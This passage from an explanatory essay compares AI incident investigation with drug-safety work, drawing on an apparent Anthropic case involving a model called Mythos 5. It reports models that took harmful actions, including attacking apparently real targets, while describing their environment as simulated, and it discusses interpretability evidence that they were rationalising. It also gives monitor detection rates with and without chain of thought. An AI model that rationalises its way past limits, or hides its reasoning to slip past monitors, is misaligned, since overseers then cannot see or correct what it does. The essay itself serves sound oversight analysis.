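Outsiders can't easily replay the published transcript either. Anthropic tested the filters on several of its released models, and every filter blocked the session within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), before the model would have taken any action.

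Drug companies also hold much of the evidence about their own products, so this difference is more legal than scientific. US companies must report serious and unexpected reactions to the regulator within 15 days of learning of them, and the regulator can inspect their records. A legislature could impose similar duties on AI developers.

### What AI investigators can do that others cannot

A drug-safety assessor works from whatever a doctor wrote down, whereas the Mythos 5 transcript records all 1,881 of the model's actions in order, along with the text it wrote between them. Resampling also lets investigators change one thing and rerun the actual model, but a climate scientist has to use a simulation of the atmosphere.

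They can also hide part of the record from whoever grades it, as trial organisers hide which patients received the drug. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of the actions when given the full Mythos 5 transcript, but about 50% when the chain of thought was removed. The result was reversed for the internal research model, where the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it. It therefore makes sense to grade each transcript with and without the chain of thought and look into any large difference.

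The most unusual advantage is access to a model's internal states. Doctors can detect a drug in a blood sample, which gives them evidence of exposure separate from the illness. If researchers could read a model's beliefs and aims directly, they would have similar evidence, and the circularity problem would largely disappear. *Interpretability* research develops tools for reading these states, and Anthropic used two of them on Mythos 5.

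One was the natural language autoencoder, which puts the model's internal activity into plain English. It gave the 44 readings that the environment was real. At one of those points, the model described a simulated payment page, while the tool's output described a real page from the payment company Stripe. Anthropic also applied the tool to 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the tool's output repeatedly described the model as rationalising.

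The other tool, the template lens, measures how closely a model's internal activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. Activity linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. The model had written no such words, so the activity may reflect uncertainty that was missing from its text.

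All these results point the same way, but Anthropic considered them "inconclusive on their own" and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That judgement seems right. A phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may merely describe an answer that argues for continuing. The Stripe page was real, so the tool may have picked up a feature of the page rather than a belief about it.

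A comparison on the internal research model helps only slightly more. The tool found signs of rationalising in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets but carried on. It found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If this second group was the 15 remaining answers to the same question, it would show zero signs about half the time even if both groups had the same true rate.

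An assessor should therefore give this evidence a likelihood ratio close to 1 until someone measures how often the tools are wrong. Anthropic could start by comparing the replays in which it told Mythos 5 plainly that the host was on the public internet with matching replays in which it told the model that everything was simulated. If the autoencoder's output also often mentioned a real environment in the second set, the 44 readings from the incident would be very weak evidence.
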